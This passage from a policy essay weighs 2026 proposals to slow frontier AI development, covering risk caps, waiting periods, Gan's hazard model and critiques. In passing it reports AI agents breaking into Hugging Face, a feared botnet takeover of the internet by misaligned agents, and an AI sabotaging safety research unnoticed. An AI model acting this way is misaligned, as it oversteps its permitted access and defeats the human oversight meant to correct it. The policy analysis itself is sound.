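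The group most favors a limit on risk, if governments can run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, say, 1% a month. A company could meet the cap by slowing down or by making its models safer. The group admits that this cap is, in one sense, enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. The limit also relies on the assessors' judgment, which companies would try to influence and a government could use against a company it disliked.

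The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing today, but all of them support trying milder versions now.

IFP is less sure that the danger will materialize. It notes that Anthropic's tests show a steeper rise in capability with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. IFP would therefore define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and act only if companies cross those thresholds. Companies would then have incentives to move compute and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI. AI could still progress much faster than it does today under this version.

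People who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional rule. But IFP leaves the hardest part, choosing the thresholds, for later analysis. Its 23 recommendations are mostly preparation, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

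He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models reveal far more, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His three steps are to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, to coordinate among democracies, and to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

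The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026) describes its five parts in *AI*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and testers could block both training and release. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and it could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

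### What companies and governments have done

Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, former Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all supported the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

On September 29 the White House chose a voluntary approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord could make companies more careful, but it does not set a pace for AI development. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,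 Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The administration also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Anthropic has gone further on its own. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices from inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

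Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

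Häggström supposes that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The 14-day wait is therefore useful mostly as a trial of the rule. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

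### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Regulators who limit danger may have to accept a long delay, which may let a rival take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when regulators can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to finish development by a deadline. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

A lab in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its monthly hazard rate is

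**hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)**

State hazard measures state risk, and step hazard measures transition risk. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard.

In Gan's main scenario, a lab developing AI at full speed spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. As in his model of pauses between countries, compute doubles every six months, and development at full speed takes 18 months from the point when engineering is automated. The probability of catastrophe over those 18 months is 75%, and three-quarters of the cumulative risk comes in the last three.

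The ceiling is a hazard rate of about 0.05 a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Under the deadline, every stage of development can arrive up to 12 months late, so the lab has 30 months in total. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the lab put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take 17.2 months.

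That fits within 30 months, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, the work takes more than 30 months even if the lab does nothing else, and no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so regulators don't know which case applies.

Gan's learn-first policy spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. The lab's compute quadruples in that time, so following the original development schedule then takes 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. With the assumed productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the 69% minimum, the learn-first policy's probability is 8%.

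Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years of services, and it is that low only because services are worth so much more after development finishes. If regulators could rule out the possibility that safety research is less productive than assumed, a milder version would be enough. The lab would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute. This would reduce the loss to 4.1% and leave an 8% risk, so better evidence about safety research would make pacing much less of a sacrifice.

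The learn-first policy also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of those lessons no longer applied, the policy would work only if productivity were slightly higher than assumed.

### If safety research achieves nothing

In the same model, pacing can also raise the probability of catastrophe. The table gives the change in percentage points when the probability at full speed is 75% and each rule delays development by up to about a year.

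| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum compute shares | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, with freed compute going to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.7 |
| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Ceiling on risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | – |

Minimum shares slow the lab at every level of capability. In this version, capability research gets 7.7% of compute instead of 50%, which makes it about 2.5 times slower. If people learn nothing from safety research in the meantime, the extra months with each model only add state risk.

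The pause in the last column starts in the first month, when the lab's model is still fairly safe, so 12 months of waiting add only 0.028 to cumulative risk. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so research is twice as fast when it resumes. The lab then passes the dangerous levels more quickly, which reduces cumulative risk by 0.201. Overall, cumulative risk falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

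The pause therefore helps because the lab spends less time at the dangerous levels, which is also why acceleration helps in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, since the lab would be waiting with an already dangerous model. Like Gan's model of agreements, this one leaves out the extra danger that people fear from compute overhang.

The ceiling performs surprisingly badly, given that the AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option. When safety research is weak, a lab has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that the danger, though lower each month, adds up over many more months. But Gan's lab follows a mechanical rule, and good assessors might find a better way to comply.

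All these figures depend on judgments rather than measurements. The 75% probability, the 18 months and the assumed productivity of safety research all come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk would reduce every hazard proportionally but leave the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged. The model also assumes that labs obey the rules and that somebody can measure the hazard, and neither assumption is likely to be fully true.

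### Carlsmith's case for restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general case in two 2025 essays, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* and *AI for AI safety*. He thinks safety depends on progress in safety methods, accurate assessment of risk, and the ability to hold back AI capabilities when safety requires it. Restraint can make up for failures elsewhere. People who know they can't yet make a model safe can still avoid building it, as long as they are able to stop.

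Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can do a great deal of safety research but can't yet overpower humanity. AI would also speed up capability research during this period, so the world might pass through it in months. Restraint would make it last longer. His argument depends on people recognizing this period and using it well, not on their understanding alignment today. But an AI good enough to do the research may also be good enough to sabotage it without anyone noticing.

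Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the timing of a pause matters. If, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of what people learned early becomes useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2 instead of the first month. But a pause at the best time cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, and an immediate one by 44.8, so the timing matters much less than pausing at all.

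### Could a pause become permanent?

Critics fear that a temporary limit on AI would never end. Officials are much more likely to be blamed for a disaster caused by a technology they approved than for a cure that nobody discovered, which gives them a reason to keep the limit in place. A rule that lasts until AI is "proven safe" might last forever, because no test can prove that. Bostrom has counted an end to all invention as an existential catastrophe. A permanent halt to AI would also leave the world exposed to cheap weapons without the protection AI might have offered.

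If losing advanced AI forever were as bad as extinction, even a small chance of a pause becoming permanent would matter. A pause that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15% would then be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 6%. People who think a world without superintelligence could still be good would accept a higher chance.

The Asilomar pause ended after about seven months and the American funding pause on gain-of-function research after three years, but the rules for nuclear power stayed strict for decades. The Asilomar pause came with a meeting at which the scientists would decide what to do next, whereas the nuclear rules were ordinary regulations that stayed in force unless somebody changed them. An AI law could copy Asilomar by expiring on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it.

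The objection applies more to some of the 2026 proposals than to others. Amodei's waiting period ends automatically after a set number of days. The AI Futures Project expects American pacing to be short-lived anyway, because the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. With an international agreement, permanence is a serious possibility. Cheaper AI makes such an agreement hard to sustain, but governments that built enough surveillance to sustain it for decades might not want to give up that surveillance.

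### Delayed benefits and stronger rivals

Pacing would also delay the benefits of the next models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If pacing delays such cures by a year, the people who need them that year lose the most.

The loss is smaller if companies use the time to spread the AI they already have. Customers get 45% of compute when development runs at full speed in Gan's scenario, but at least 70% under the AI Futures Project's example, so for a while they would get more service from existing models. IFP's version has a similar aim. Neither proposal would help a patient whose cure depends on a model that nobody has trained yet, but both would be much better for customers than Gan's learn-first policy.

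Rivals could use the delay to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to do so, which leaves room for a short pause. China might also follow the American example, because it too wants AI to be safe. Amodei and IFP would combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports to protect the American lead. This might make cooperation with China harder, since the United States would be asking it to accept limits while trying to hold it back.

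Competition among American companies is a more immediate obstacle. Parekh reports Amodei saying that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei says that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Who should set the pace?

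In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting Amodei or the rest of the industry decide what to do about it. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit on everyone's speed could protect the leader's position, even if the leader proposes it sincerely.

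Amodei can answer the charge that he only wants to regulate himself by pointing out that he is asking for laws that would bind his own company. Under those laws, testers could stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits.

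But no such law exists yet, so company leaders set the pace by default. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that it encourages its competitors to run both races. Anthropic also shows the limits of voluntary action, because its chief executive wants at least 60 days but the company chose 14 rather than adopt the longer period alone. So although Karpf's objection is a poor argument against pacing, it is a good argument for legislation.

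### Where the falling-cost argument comes in

None of these proposals uses the falling cost of mass harm as a reason to speed up AI development. IFP comes closest to a direct answer, accepting that the cost is falling but rejecting faster AI as the remedy. It warns that AI may help attackers in some fields before anyone can build defenses, and that automated research would leave even less time to prepare. It therefore recommends spending on biological and cyber defense now, whatever happens to the pace of AI.

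Amodei also treats the falling cost of biological and cyber attacks as a reason for caution. He says his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He therefore uses part of the falling-cost argument to oppose stopping AI development, but not to support speeding it up.

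Gan's model leaves out cheap weapons, but they are easy to add. Suppose the full-speed risk from AI is only 5%, near the bottom of the range in the surveys, and that finished AI would end the danger from every other weapon. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the learn-first policy removes almost all of that 5% and delays the protection by one year. The delay is worthwhile unless the danger from other weapons exceeds about 5% a year. That is fifty times the 0.1% in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and a danger that started at 0.1% and doubled every five years would take about 28 years to reach it. If safety research achieves nothing, the same policy slightly raises the risk from AI and leaves the world exposed to cheap weapons for another year.
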